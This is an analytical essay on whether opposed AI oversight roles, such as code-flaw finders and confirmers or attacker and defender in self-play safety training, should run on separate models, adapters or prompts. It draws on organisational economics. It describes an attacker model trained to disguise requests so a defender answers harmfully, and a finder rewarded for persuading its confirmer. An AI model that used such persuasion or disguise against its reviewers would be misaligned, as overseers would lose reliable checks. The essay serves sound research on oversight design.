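# Separate models or one model with modes for conflicting oversight roles

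## Oversight roles with opposed aims, and the ways to separate them

AI oversight means checking AI systems and what they produce, from the code they write to the way they respond under attack. People once did nearly all of this work, but language models now do a large part of it, mainly because models also produce much of the material that needs checking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its code output per engineer tripled within a year and that human review became a bottleneck.

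An oversight role is one job within that work, such as attacking a system, reviewing its output, confirming a suspected fault or approving a release. Some of these jobs have conflicting aims. A reviewer that suspects everything is a poor judge of which suspicions are sound, and one that reports only confirmed faults will leave out faults it merely suspects. An organization that uses models for both jobs has to decide how separate to keep them. It can use two different models, one model with a small set of extra weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) for each role, or one unchanged model with a different instruction for each role. The choice arises when developers train the models and again when the finished models are put to use, and it can differ between the two stages.

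A system that checks code changes for security flaws illustrates the problem. Before a programmer's change enters the product, models examine it in two roles. The finder looks for as many possible problems as it can, including by writing attacks that would exploit them. The confirmer checks each of the finder's flags and passes on only those it judges real, which a person then reads. Anthropic's own code review product works roughly this way. At the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, "Hunter" agents try to break the code, and other agents try to disprove what the hunters report.

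### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of real problems that a checker flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real problems. A checker can be perfect on one measure and still be useless or nearly so. It would have perfect recall if it flagged every change, and it might have perfect precision if it flagged only one glaring flaw a year.

Suppose 1,000 changes come in and 20 of them contain a security flaw. The finder catches 90% of flaws (its recall) and wrongly flags 10% of clean changes (its false-alarm rate). It therefore catches 18 of the 20 flaws and also flags 98 of the 980 clean changes. Only 18 of its 116 flags are real, a precision of 15.5%. Precision is this low mostly because flaws are rare. If 200 of the 1,000 changes had flaws, the same finder would produce 180 true flags and 80 false ones, a precision of 69%.

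Adding a confirmer that keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones leaves 16.2 true flags and 4.9 false ones on average. Precision rises to 77%, but recall drops to 81% because the confirmer discards a tenth of the real flaws the finder caught. The confirmer can only remove flags, so it cannot recover the two flaws the finder missed. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), which pairs a conventional vulnerability scanner with a language model that rechecks each alert, notes that the recall of the pair cannot exceed that of the first stage.

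Real gains can be much smaller than the invented ones. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) reports 20 runs of an AI agent that attacks software, some with its verification stage removed. The analysis was fixed in advance. Median precision was 0.471 with the stage and 0.353 without it. Recall did not differ significantly, though there were too few runs to show that it stayed the same. A further 40 runs showed that the model acting as verifier did the filtering; fixed acceptance rules in ordinary code removed no false positives when used alone. The targets were deliberately vulnerable lab systems, and the stage typically suppressed only two findings per run, so the results are weak evidence of how a confirmer would perform when given a hundred false flags.

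The 5% figure in the example also assumes that the confirmer is rarely fooled by what fooled the finder. But the clean code that reaches a confirmer has already looked dangerous to one model, and a second model with the same training may misread it in the same way. If the confirmer shares the finder's blind spots and keeps half of the false flags, 49 survive alongside the 16.2 true ones, and precision is only 25%. Recall stays at 81%, so anyone tracking recall alone would miss the drop in precision. Mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. Because of them, a confirmer that does well on randomly chosen code may do much worse when it checks flags from a finder that resembles it.

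*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an extreme case. In a search for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, ten reviewer agents unanimously confirmed a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt messages by watching how a program reacts to malformed ones. Another model instance, which had not seen the earlier discussion, then compiled the library and ran a test, which showed that the flaw did not exist. Ten reviewers who make the same mistake are worth little more than one, and the evidence that corrected them here came from running the program. Agarwal made such tests mandatory afterwards.

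Shared errors can also lower recall. In the same campaign, the reviewers unanimously rejected a finding in a colour-management library, but a human later revived it and it turned out to be a real vulnerability. Across seven targets, the pipeline rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates, which suggests that a finder with 15.5% precision is plausible.

### What a flag is worth

Whether 77% precision at 81% recall beats 15.5% at 90% depends on what mistakes cost. OpenAI's researchers faced this when they built a code reviewer for daily use, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of a flag:

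**P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

A person has to check every flag, whether or not it is right. A false alarm also leads to a wasted fix and lost trust.

Suppose catching a real flaw early saves 100 units, a human check uses 5, and a false alarm loses another 15. If p is the probability that a flag is correct, the expected value of showing it to a person is 100p − 5 − 15(1 − p), which is zero when p = 20/115, or about 17%. Only flags more likely than that to be correct are worth showing. In general, the break-even probability is the loss from checking plus the loss from a false alarm, divided by the saving from a caught flaw plus the loss from a false alarm.

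The finder's list, at 15.5%, falls just short. Showing its 116 flags to a person unfiltered loses about 250 units in total. Filtering them with the good confirmer instead gains about 1,440, and using the confirmer with shared blind spots gains about 560. These totals exclude the cost of running the confirmer. Correlated errors therefore remove more than half of the value here, but the second check still helps.

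When false alarms waste only the time spent checking them, the break-even probability falls from 17% to 5%. If a machine also does the checking, which uses 1 unit instead of 5, it falls to 1%. The confirmer then makes the list less valuable, reducing it from 1,684 units to about 1,599, because the 1.8 real flaws it discards would have saved more units than checking all the false flags uses.

When a developer uses an automatic checker to score a model's practice answers during training, false alarms are common but do little harm, because no engineer has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checkers in training but want the reviewer that people see to avoid false alarms. They think a single verifier used for both settings risks failing in both. One reason is that a code-writing model that learns to please an over-sensitive checker may pick up an overcautious style, which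 makes its work harder to review.

The formula treats the false-alarm cost as fixed, but it probably rises with the number of false alarms. In Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), a guide based on work with security teams, several teams report that engineers who receive mostly unexploitable findings lose trust and stop engaging with the reports, including the good ones. Agarwal recalls that the maintainers of curl, a common file-transfer program, permanently closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. At the sample costs, a report with a 5% chance of being right gives its reader an expected loss of about 14 units.

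### Threshold conflict and reward conflict

The finder and confirmer may have only a threshold conflict, meaning that they differ only in how suspicious a change must be before they report it. Both are meant to report real flaws and leave clean code alone, and both could rank the 1,000 changes from most to least suspicious in the same order. The finder should report any change with more than, say, a 1% chance of a flaw, because a cheap machine check follows. The confirmer should forward only changes above 17%, because a person reviews them next. One model that can judge its own confidence reasonably well could in principle serve both roles, and a role prompt, which assigns a model a role without changing its weights, may be enough to shift the threshold.

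There is some evidence that it does. Trębacz and colleagues steer their reviewers with guidelines that range from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to a request for as many findings as possible. Recall rises and precision falls as the guidelines ask for more findings. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns users about the same effect. A model told to "be conservative" may investigate as thoroughly as before, identify the bugs, and then leave out those it judges to be below the bar. Precision typically goes up and measured recall can go down, even though the model is better at finding bugs than its predecessors. Anthropic instead suggests a finder prompt that asks for every issue, with a confidence level and a severity for each, and tells the model that a separate step will filter them.

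An instruction can move the threshold, but one pass may still be unable to apply two thresholds at once. Anthropic reports that discovery agents that also had to verify their findings left out real flaws that a separate verification step would have confirmed. The company is describing its own experience rather than a controlled comparison, and it gives no figures. If the account is accurate, it supports splitting discovery and verification into two steps, but it does not yet justify using two models.

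Training also leaves models with different balances between recall and precision. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sorts recent models into recall-oriented and precision-oriented groups. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of known issues, but only 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping, while Claude Opus 5 caught fewer issues with a higher share of useful comments. These results come from a vendor's own pipeline, and different reports used different prompts and judges. To fill separate finding and confirming roles, giving one model a different prompt for each is a simpler first step than using a model from each group.

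A reward conflict is harder to settle, because one role gains exactly when the other loses. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a scoring system rates a model's outputs and training shifts the model's weights towards those that scored well. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train a single model to attack and to defend. The model disguises a request as the attacker, then answers it as the defender under a different instruction. A judge model then labels the exchange. If the answer is harmless, the defender earns a fixed reward and the attacker loses the same amount; if it is harmful, the signs reverse. A second score works the same way for refusals, so the attacker is also rewarded for getting the defender to refuse a harmless request.

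No threshold satisfies both sides of that game, because the two core rewards always sum to zero, and one set of weights receives both signals. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that the attacker therefore cannot adapt without altering the defender, and that this weakens the attacks. Liu and colleagues still obtained clearly safer models with this method, so opposed rewards in one model do not by themselves make training fail, but how much they impair it is an open question. *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair* uses the same structure for code, with one model that alternates between planting bugs and fixing them. The bugs get harder as the fixing improves.

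A finder and a confirmer can have either of the two conflicts, depending on how their designers score them. If the finder earns credit for real flaws and the confirmer for correct verdicts, a true flag benefits both, and they conflict only over the threshold. If the finder instead earns credit for every flag the confirmer accepts, and the confirmer for every flag it rejects, the two are opponents, and the finder has a reason to learn to persuade the confirmer.

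Anthropic advises users to have the verifier assume that each finding is a false positive and look for reasons why it is wrong. This adversarial prompt creates no conflict between rewards, because a finished model receives no reward and its weights do not change. Rewards conflict only during training, and that conflict affects later use only through the habits the model learned.

### Degrees of separation

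The finder and the confirmer can share a conversation, the habits a model learns when trained for a role, and the base model's knowledge and gaps. The arrangements below run from the least separation to the most.

| Arrangement | What the roles stop sharing | What they still share | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | Nothing | Conversation, trained habits, base knowledge | Only the extra text |
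| Fresh session with another role prompt | The conversation | Trained habits, base knowledge | A second run that reads the code again |
| Separate adapters on one base model | Habits from role training | The frozen base model | A small training run for each role |
| Separately trained copies of one base model | All weights after the copies part | Knowledge and gaps from the common starting point | Full training and storage for each role |
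| Models from different developers | The base model itself | Whatever data and methods the developers have in common | A second supplier, and perhaps a weaker reviewer |

In theory, the second arrangement is enough to resolve a threshold conflict. A reward conflict in training eases only with the third, where the two roles no longer train the same weights. Errors that come from the base model may persist under the first four arrangements.

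A fresh session is a new run of a model that sees none of the earlier conversation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) calls this context independence, meaning that the reviewer's findings depend only on the work and not on the transcript that produced it. A verifier that reads the finder's reasoning may simply agree with it, so Anthropic recommends giving the verifier a fresh container with no shared files, and only the codebase plus the written finding or the proof of concept, a small program that triggers the flaw. Agarwal likewise gives some critics the claim without the argument for it. Some influence remains, because the verifier has to be told what flaw to confirm, and this already hints at the answer. A fresh session also loses useful information, such as the finder's discovery that a certain input comes from a trusted source, which the verifier then has to work out again.

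Song's scheme has two further kinds of independence. A reviewer has temporal independence if it remembers no earlier round of review on the same work, and structural independence if it is not subordinate to the work's author. A reviewer can have or lack either kind, whether it is the same model as the author or a different one.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a base model while keeping the base model's own weights frozen. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a large table of weights unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers, a correction of rank 16 takes about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. La Malfa and colleagues give the attacker and defender separate adapters, so that a reward earned in one role no longer changes the weights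 of the other. They say this requires training up to 100 times fewer parameters than full retraining. The system can keep one copy of the base model in memory and swap adapters. This approach requires training the roles, so a team that only writes prompts can't use it.

Separately trained copies give each role its own full set of weights. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that two distinct models guarantee independence between the roles, but require a lot of compute. Role training can change parts of the base model that an adapter would barely affect. Yet both copies begin with the same knowledge. If the base model never learned to recognize some class of flaw, neither copy will recognize it unless its later training happens to cover that class. If the developer had already tuned the starting model to follow instructions, the copies also inherit the habits from that tuning.

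Using another developer's model is the only step that replaces the base model, and even then the separation is partial. Song notes that a different model may still share training data and make correlated errors, and cites earlier work in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Switching developers can also change the quality of the review. In Song's experiment, a lightweight outside model scored no higher than the original model reviewing its own work in a fresh session, so an organization that picks a confirmer for being different may get a less skilled one. It also has to let a second company's model read its code.

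## Theories of when to split conflicting tasks between people or units

Organization theorists and economists asked whether one person or department should do two conflicting jobs long before the question arose for models. Their answers differ mainly because some attribute the difficulty of combining the jobs to habit and others to pay. Still others point out that divided work must eventually be recombined, which is expensive.

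### Why exploitation crowds out exploration

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement and use of what an organization already knows. An organization needs both, and they compete for the same time and money. In a security team, the finder mostly explores and the confirmer mostly exploits, although a finder who works through a familiar list of attacks is also exploiting.

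Exploitation produces results sooner and more reliably than exploration, and the people who did the work can see them. People who learn from experience therefore drift towards exploitation, even when exploration is worth more on average. Suppose an engineer can spend each day on familiar checks, which reliably find 5 flaws, or on an untried technique with a 10% daily chance of exposing a family of 100. The untried technique finds twice as many flaws on average. But after five days, 59% of the engineers who tried it would have found nothing, while a colleague who kept to the familiar checks would have found 25 flaws. Most would reasonably conclude that new techniques are not worthwhile. Practice then widens the gap, because success at a task builds skill, which makes further success more likely. March warns that people can become so skilled at an inferior activity that it crowds out a better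 one.

March's simulation models a related process in a whole organization. Reality consists of 30 facts, each randomly set to 1 or −1. Fifty individuals start with a random belief about each fact (1, −1 or none), and the organization has a "code" of official beliefs, which starts out blank. In each period, wherever the code contains a belief that differs from an individual's, the individual adopts the code's belief with probability p₁, the speed of socialization. The code also changes in response to the individuals who are right about more facts than it is. If k more of these individuals disagree with the code on a fact than agree with it, the code's belief about that fact changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where p₂ is the code's speed of learning. For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, the probability is 87.5%.

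Nobody in the model observes reality. Knowledge improves only because the code copies its better-informed members and the members copy the code, including its errors. According to *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends the model, one of March's most important insights is that suitably organized actors can learn where isolated individuals cannot. But each round of copying also makes the members' beliefs more alike, until everyone holds the same beliefs, some of them false, and learning stops.

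The organization ends up with the most knowledge when the code learns quickly from individuals who learn slowly from it. Slow learners keep their unusual beliefs long enough for the code to pick up the correct ones. For any given average learning speed, a mix of fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) and slow learners (p₁ = 0.1) does better than a uniform group. Fast learners get most of the benefit during the process, so nobody has a personal reason to learn slowly.

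New recruits also bring in differences because, although they know less than the people they replace, less of what they know is already in the code. March tests this in a world where each fact has a 2% chance of flipping in every period. If nobody leaves, the code's accuracy rises for a while and then falls to chance, because once all the members agree, their beliefs can no longer improve the code. If each member has a 10% chance of being replaced in every period, accuracy stays at a moderate level.

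These results support protecting dissent, but they only indirectly support separate departments, because the model has no departments or division of tasks. A separate unit is one way to keep some people from absorbing the code too quickly, and hiring outsiders is another. Isolation alone is also useless, because the gains come from the code learning quickly from people who deviate from it.

March also argues that when only the best result in a large field counts, a competitor gains from being variable as well as from being good on average, and that variability matters more as the number of rivals grows. Several independent projects can then beat a single coordinated one, even if the coordinated one has a higher average. The search for attacks resembles such a contest because one working exploit is enough, however poor the other attempts were. Confirmation is different because a confirmer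 has to be reliable on every flag.

### Separate units, one flexible unit, or alternation

Management researchers call an organization ambidextrous if it can both explore and exploit, and they have proposed three ways to get there.

Structural separation gives exploration and exploitation to different organizational units. Tushman and O'Reilly (1996), in *Ambidextrous Organizations*, describe how a successful firm builds its structure and culture around its current business, and both hold it back when the market shifts. They recommend keeping units with contradictory structures and cultures in one firm, held together by a senior team. The argument assumes that habits belong to a unit as a whole and that one unit cannot easily sustain two opposing sets of habits.

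In contextual ambidexterity, the same people or unit divide their effort between serving the current business and adapting. Gibson and Birkinshaw (2004) introduced the idea in *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity*. They argue that managers can create a setting of discipline, stretch, support and trust in which individuals judge for themselves when to do each. This avoids the isolation of a separate unit whose ideas nobody else adopts. It is also more demanding for each person, who has to be good at both activities and recognize which one is needed.

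In sequential switching, a whole unit alternates between exploration and exploitation. People need only one set of habits at a time, but they have to change habits at every switch, and one activity is always on hold. This approach suits a project with distinct phases better than a steady stream of code changes, although a reviewer could still spend the morning searching and the afternoon confirming.

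Later writers usually trace structural separation to Duncan's *The Ambidextrous Organization* (1976), but it is at least as much a source for alternation as for separate departments. Duncan argued that a loose organization with few rules is better at starting innovations, and a tighter one with clear rules and central authority is better at carrying them out. His "dual structures" for innovation allowed the same organization to adopt the loose form while it worked out an idea and the tight form when it put the idea into practice.

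### When one task is easier to measure

The organizational answers largely omit what people gain personally from each activity, which is the focus of Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Such pay may make teachers work harder, but it may also lead them to drop what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and good writing. In the model, an employer wants several tasks done and has at best a noisy measure of each. The worker receives a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, and decides how much attention to give each task.

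For their main results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker's attention comes from a single pool, so an extra hour of work is equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. The worker will then divide attention between two tasks only if both pay equally well at the margin. If one pays better, the worker gives it all their attention. When nobody can measure performance on the second task, its bonus has to be zero, so an employer who cares about that task must also set the first bonus to zero.

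They prove a version of this for a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not care. Suppose the contractor will put in ten hours for a fixed fee, and the value of the job is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. The contractor has no reason to prefer one split over another, so he agrees to the client's request for five hours of each, which produces a value of 25. A bonus for speed might raise the total to twelve hours, but all twelve would go to speed and the value would be zero. The example relies on the model's assumption that people will do some work without a bonus.

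An employer who still wants strong incentives can split the job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two workers and many small tasks, the employer should give all the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, who gets stronger bonuses and more work, and give the rest to the other. The two jobs should differ as much as possible in how easily their tasks can be measured, even though the workers are identical.

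A security team can easily count the exploits that run. Judging whether someone was right to dismiss a flag is much harder, because a missed flaw may come to light months later or never. Under the theory, the finder should therefore get a bonus and the confirmer something close to a fixed salary. One person who had both duties and earned a bonus for each exploit would neglect the dismissals.

This argument depends on how well each task can be measured, not on whether their aims conflict. Two tasks that serve the same aim may need separating if only one of them can be measured, while tasks with opposed aims could stay in one job if their measures are equally good. The argument does not hold when work on one task makes the other easier, because in a more general version of the model, a bonus for the measured task then helps the unmeasured one too. Writing a working exploit may be such a case,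 since it both finds a flaw and proves it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that each task should be one person's responsibility, because every bonus exposes its recipient to luck in how performance is measured, and sharing a task exposes two people instead of one. This is a weak argument against second reviewers. In their model, two people's attention to a task is interchangeable, so the second reader never sees anything the first would have missed.

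If an employer cannot split a job, it can forbid the tempting alternative instead of paying a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention offices that ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. A team could similarly bar its confirmers from filing their own findings. The same reasoning makes contextual ambidexterity look fragile, because a firm that trusts its staff to divide their own time but pays them for the measurable half of the work should expect them to favor that half.

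### When pay depends on the decision

Some conflicts remain even when the two tasks are equally hard and equally visible. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask whether one impartial investigator or two partisans should gather evidence for a decision that needs it on both sides. Tirole (1993) presents an early version of their joint model in *The Internal Organization of Government*, and the following example uses the algebra from that version.

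A company must decide whether to release a software change to everyone, withdraw it, or leave it in limited testing. It releases the change if it has evidence only of safety, withdraws it if it has evidence only of danger, and leaves it in testing if it has evidence of both or neither. Searching for one kind of evidence costs the investigator 12 units and succeeds 60% of the time. The company cannot specify in advance what counts as good evidence, so it bases the investigator's pay on the decision. The investigator receives 50 units if the change is released or withdrawn, and nothing if it stays in testing.

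| What a single investigator does | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus | Cost of searching | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches in one direction | 60% | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Searches in both and reports everything | 48% | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Searches in both and may hide findings | 84% | 42 | 24 | 18 |

An investigator who has to report everything will search in only one direction. A second search costs another 12 units and lowers the chance of a bonus, because 36% of the time both searches succeed and the findings cancel. A larger bonus strengthens the incentive to stop at one search. With a bonus of 100 units, the investigator gains an average of 48 from one search and 24 from two. Paying more for one of the two decisions only leads the investigator to search for evidence on that side. Tirole shows that when a search succeeds more than half the time, no scheme of payments based on the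 decision will get one investigator to search in both directions.

Two advocates will carry out both searches. One earns 50 units only if the company releases the change, and the other only if the company withdraws it. Each wins when their own search succeeds (probability 0.6) and the opponent's fails (0.4), which happens 24% of the time. Each advocate's expected reward is therefore 12 units, equal to the cost of a search, so the company gets both searches for an expected 24 units. In general, the bonus must equal the cost of a search divided by x(1 − x), where x is the search's chance of success.

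If searches succeed only 30% of the time, the findings cancel in just 9% of cases, and a single investigator will search both ways for a bonus of 100 units. The company then no longer needs two advocates to get both searches, but they are still cheaper. They cost an expected 24 units, compared with 42 for the investigator if the company cannot charge a fee for the chance to earn the bonus.

The result depends heavily on pay being tied to the decision. If the company can recognize evidence, it can pay 20 units for each piece. That covers the cost of a search (0.6 × 20 = 12), and one investigator will search for evidence on both sides as readily as two would. The case for advocates is therefore weaker for software flaws that can be demonstrated by running a program than for vaguer questions, such as whether a system is safe enough to release. However, *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisans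 cost less than impartial agents even when contracts can reward the information itself.

Using advocates also has drawbacks. An advocate who finds evidence for the other side has no reason to reveal it. If the opponent finds nothing, the company stays with limited testing even though one advocate has evidence for a different decision, so Tirole expects too much indecision. Letting a single investigator hide findings creates the opposite problem. The second search then becomes worthwhile, as the last row of the table shows (a slightly larger bonus would tip the balance), but 36% of the time the investigator has evidence on both sides and shows only one.

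Tirole also assumes that the decision maker will make the best decision on the evidence presented, which he calls a strong assumption. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, point out that *Advocates* also assumes the decision maker can commit beforehand to payments that depend on the outcome. Without that commitment, it is no longer obvious how an opponent affects an advocate's search effort.

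*Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (Stephenson, 2011) describes a broader difficulty with public officials. Rules that lead officials to make the best use of the information they have may give them little reason to gather more, and a designer usually has only crude tools for pursuing both goals at once. For oversight, this suggests that the person best placed to weigh a case fairly may be a poor choice to search for cases.

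Tirole gives another reason to divide authority, unrelated to evidence. Suppose a public project has overrun its budget, and finishing it would cost another 10 units and bring benefits of 12, of which 7 are money. An official who weighs all the benefits will finish it no matter how much has already been wasted. The project's managers know this, so they have little reason to control costs at the start. If an overrun instead gives control to a finance ministry that counts only money, the ministry will stop the project because 7 is less than 10, and that threat gives the managers a reason to control costs. A release team has the same problem if it always approves nearly finished products because fixing them would take too long. A separate approver with a narrower brief might help for the same reason.

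### Dividing for a time, then reintegrating

All these arguments for separation leave out how one unit's choices affect the other's. Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003), in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, study this by simulating a firm that must find a good combination of activities after its market changes. They compare three forms. A centralized firm makes every decision for the firm as a whole, a decentralized firm leaves decisions to two independent divisions, and a temporarily decentralized firm starts out divided and later reintegrates. When interactions among the firm's activities are pervasive, the temporarily decentralized firm performs best in the long run.

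An invented example shows how that can happen. Divisions A and B each earn 5 units of profit. A could make a change that raises its own profit to 6 but cuts B's to 2. Central managers who consider one change at a time reject it, because the total would fall from 10 to 8. If A decides for itself, it makes the change, and B then responds with a change that would have been useless before but now raises each division's profit to 7, for a total of 14. But A, still free to act alone, makes another change that raises its profit to 8 and cuts B's to 3, so a permanently divided firm ends with 11. If headquarters takes back control at this point, it reverses A's last change and restores the total to 14.

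Dividing the firm gets it away from a mediocre arrangement that any single change would make worse, and reintegrating it stops the two halves from harming each other. Siggelkow and Levinthal find that divided exploration performs worse in the short run than centralized exploration, and that the best length for the divided phase tends to grow as interactions increase. They also find that even when a problem splits cleanly into modules, a firm can gain from temporarily assigning decisions in a way that creates unnecessary links between them, particularly if each module is complex. The recommendation to divide first and reintegrate later assumes that the firm can reorganize when it needs to and has enough time to make up the early losses.

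The result supports letting finders pursue suspicions for a while before anyone applies the confirmer's standard to them, but it does not support a split in which the finder and confirmer never work from a common view of the case.

Structural separation therefore needs someone to integrate the results. In the invented firm, neither division counts the losses it causes the other, so only someone responsible for both will reverse A's last step. Tushman and O'Reilly assign this work to the senior team, which must also protect the exploring unit's budget because the exploiting unit can nearly always show more certain returns. In the advocates model, the decision maker does this work, because two one-sided cases don't produce a decision on their own.

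An oversight team also needs someone to set the threshold for passing on a flag, since the two roles will call for different thresholds, and someone who can reopen a rejected finding, as a human did in Agarwal's campaign. An organization that counts only the salaries or computing costs of the two roles will underestimate the resources needed to separate them.

The multitask model, the advocates model and Tirole's account of the finance ministry rest on incentives. If rewards stop depending on results, Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker divides attention as instructed, and the investigator in the advocates model loses nothing by finding evidence for both sides. March's account and the case for structural separation rest on attention and habit. Gibson and Birkinshaw think the right setting can overcome those habits within one unit, while sequential switching requires only that a unit can change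 them between phases. Siggelkow and Levinthal's case against permanent division rests on the difficulty of coordination. The other theories mostly leave coordination to whoever manages the divided units.

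## What studies of firms found, and how far it applies to models

Management researchers have tested structural separation, contextual ambidexterity and sequential switching in firms, though rarely all three at once. The most direct comparison is *Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity* (Fourné, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 114 studies from 1991 to 2017, covering 33,492 organizations. It examined when the structural and contextual approaches help a firm balance exploration and exploitation. Structural separation helped firms of all sizes, and more so in high-technology environments, but service firms benefited from avoiding it.

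The result on size is mildly surprising, because a separate unit needs its own staff and managers, which a small firm can less easily afford. The exception for service firms is less clear-cut. *The locus of innovation* (Blindenbach-Driessen and van den Ende, 2014) used a Dutch innovation survey with an added question about whether innovation happened mostly in a dedicated unit or throughout the firm. Firms with a dedicated unit both explored and exploited more, in services as well as manufacturing. But in service firms the unit added less to exploration and to the financial gain from doing both, and such units are expensive to maintain. The two studies therefore disagree about whether separation helps service firms do both, but both suggest that it is less worthwhile there. This may be because service staff often discover what customers will want next while serving them, and a separate unit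 would lose that contact.

### Separate units and their links to the rest of the firm

O'Reilly and Tushman (2004), in *The Ambidextrous Organization*, examined 35 attempts by 15 business units in nine industries to launch breakthrough products or services. They sorted the projects by how the firm had organized them and recorded whether each produced the intended innovation.

| Design | Projects | Share that succeeded |
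|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Cross-functional team, outside the management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Independent unit, outside both the organization and its hierarchy | 4 | None |
| Separate unit, inside the senior management hierarchy | 15 | Over 90% |

At least 14 of the 15 projects in the last row succeeded, compared with roughly two of the other 20. A gap this large is very unlikely to be luck. When the new project had a separate unit with senior links, the firm's existing products also held steady or improved in almost every case, but they often declined under the other designs. The one exception was that projects inside the existing departments did as well as those in separate units when the new product was meant to replace an existing one directly.

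Separation alone did not help, since all four fully independent units failed. USA Today's online service shows how that can happen. The newspaper set up the service in 1995 on a different floor, with outside hires and its own incentives. By the end of the decade it was making only a small profit. Print executives saw it as a competitor, shared little with it and used most of the available capital. In 2000 the newspaper's president, Tom Curley, replaced the head of the service. The heads of print, online and television began meeting daily, and Curley replaced bonuses for each unit's results with a common bonus based on growth across all three. The units stayed physically separate, and the online business became profitable enough to support the company when the internet bubble burst.

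It is hard to tell which of these changes mattered, especially because Curley also dismissed 40% of the executive team. The second detailed case, Ciba Vision, has a similar problem. The contact lens maker gave six breakthrough projects their own units, and its annual sales rose from about $300 million to over $1 billion in ten years. But it also moved its entire corporate research budget to those projects.

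O'Reilly and Tushman found that performance rose substantially in seven of eight projects that moved to the favored design, and fell substantially in two of three that moved away from it. This looks more like an experiment, but firms tend to reorganize projects that are going badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. O'Reilly and Tushman also defined success generously, counting projects that put technical or market lessons to practical use even without commercial results. They had been recommending this design since 1996, so a test by researchers with no stake in it would be more convincing.

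Other research suggests that links between units matter. Geerts, Leten and colleagues (2018), in *Does Spatial Ambidexterity Pay Off?*, used patents to track where 156 large European, American and Japanese firms explored new technologies and where they refined old ones between 1995 and 2003. Firms that did both in the same regions had better technological performance. Geerts and colleagues think this is because much valuable knowledge is hard to put into words and passes between engineers mainly when they meet. They also cite a simulation in which performance was highest when small, semi-independent groups had a moderate number of links between them. Separate departments can still be near each other, so these results qualify the case for separation but don't contradict it.

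The formal design may also matter less than how people later adjust it. Zimmermann, Raisch and Cardinal (2018), in *Managing Persistent Tensions on the Frontline*, interviewed 51 people about ten innovation projects in three multinational companies. Seven projects achieved the mix of exploration and exploitation their firms had intended. Interviewees gave much less weight to senior managers' initial choice of structure than to later adjustments by the managers running the projects. Those managers often compensated for the structure they had been given, by seeking more freedom to set their own goals in projects that were part of the main business and by accepting closer control from the main business in separate projects. Many interviewees worked on the projects and may have overrated their own contribution.

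### Units that do both

The main evidence for contextual ambidexterity is Gibson and Birkinshaw's survey of business units. The published version, *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity* (2004), used answers from 4,195 people in 41 units. Their 2002 working paper, *Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity*, details the methods and results for a sample of 4,234 people, also in 41 units, from ten multinational firms.

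Employees rated their unit on alignment (whether its management systems work together towards its goals) and adaptability (whether those systems let it respond quickly to change). The researchers used the average ratings to sort the units into four groups: seven were mainly aligned, 11 mainly adaptive, 18 moderately good at both and five very good at both. Employees also rated their unit's performance by saying how far they agreed with statements such as "this organisation is achieving its full potential", and the researchers compared these ratings across the four groups.

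In the main analysis, senior and middle managers rated everything. Managers who are happy with their unit may rate it highly on every question, so Gibson and Birkinshaw repeated the analysis with the senior group rating performance and more junior staff rating alignment and adaptability. The table shows average performance on a seven-point scale.

| Group | Same people rate everything | Different people rate performance |
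|---|---|---|
| Mainly aligned | 3.21 | 3.41 |
| Mainly adaptive | 3.74 | 3.88 |
| Moderately good at both | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Very good at both | 4.60 | 4.13 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the gap between top and bottom fell from 1.39 points to 0.72, and the top two groups no longer differed significantly. Much of the best units' apparent advantage may therefore have come from having the same people answer all the questions. Junior staff may also know less about how well a unit adapts, which would make a real difference look smaller.

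The performance ratings have some outside support. Gibson and Birkinshaw averaged them for each firm, and the averages had a correlation of 0.75 with the firms' financial results relative to their industries (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship). But this check covers only ten firms. Three of the five best units also belonged to a single French automotive engineering company, and most of the mainly aligned units came from one other firm. Adding the four next most similar units to the mainly aligned group left the ranking unchanged.

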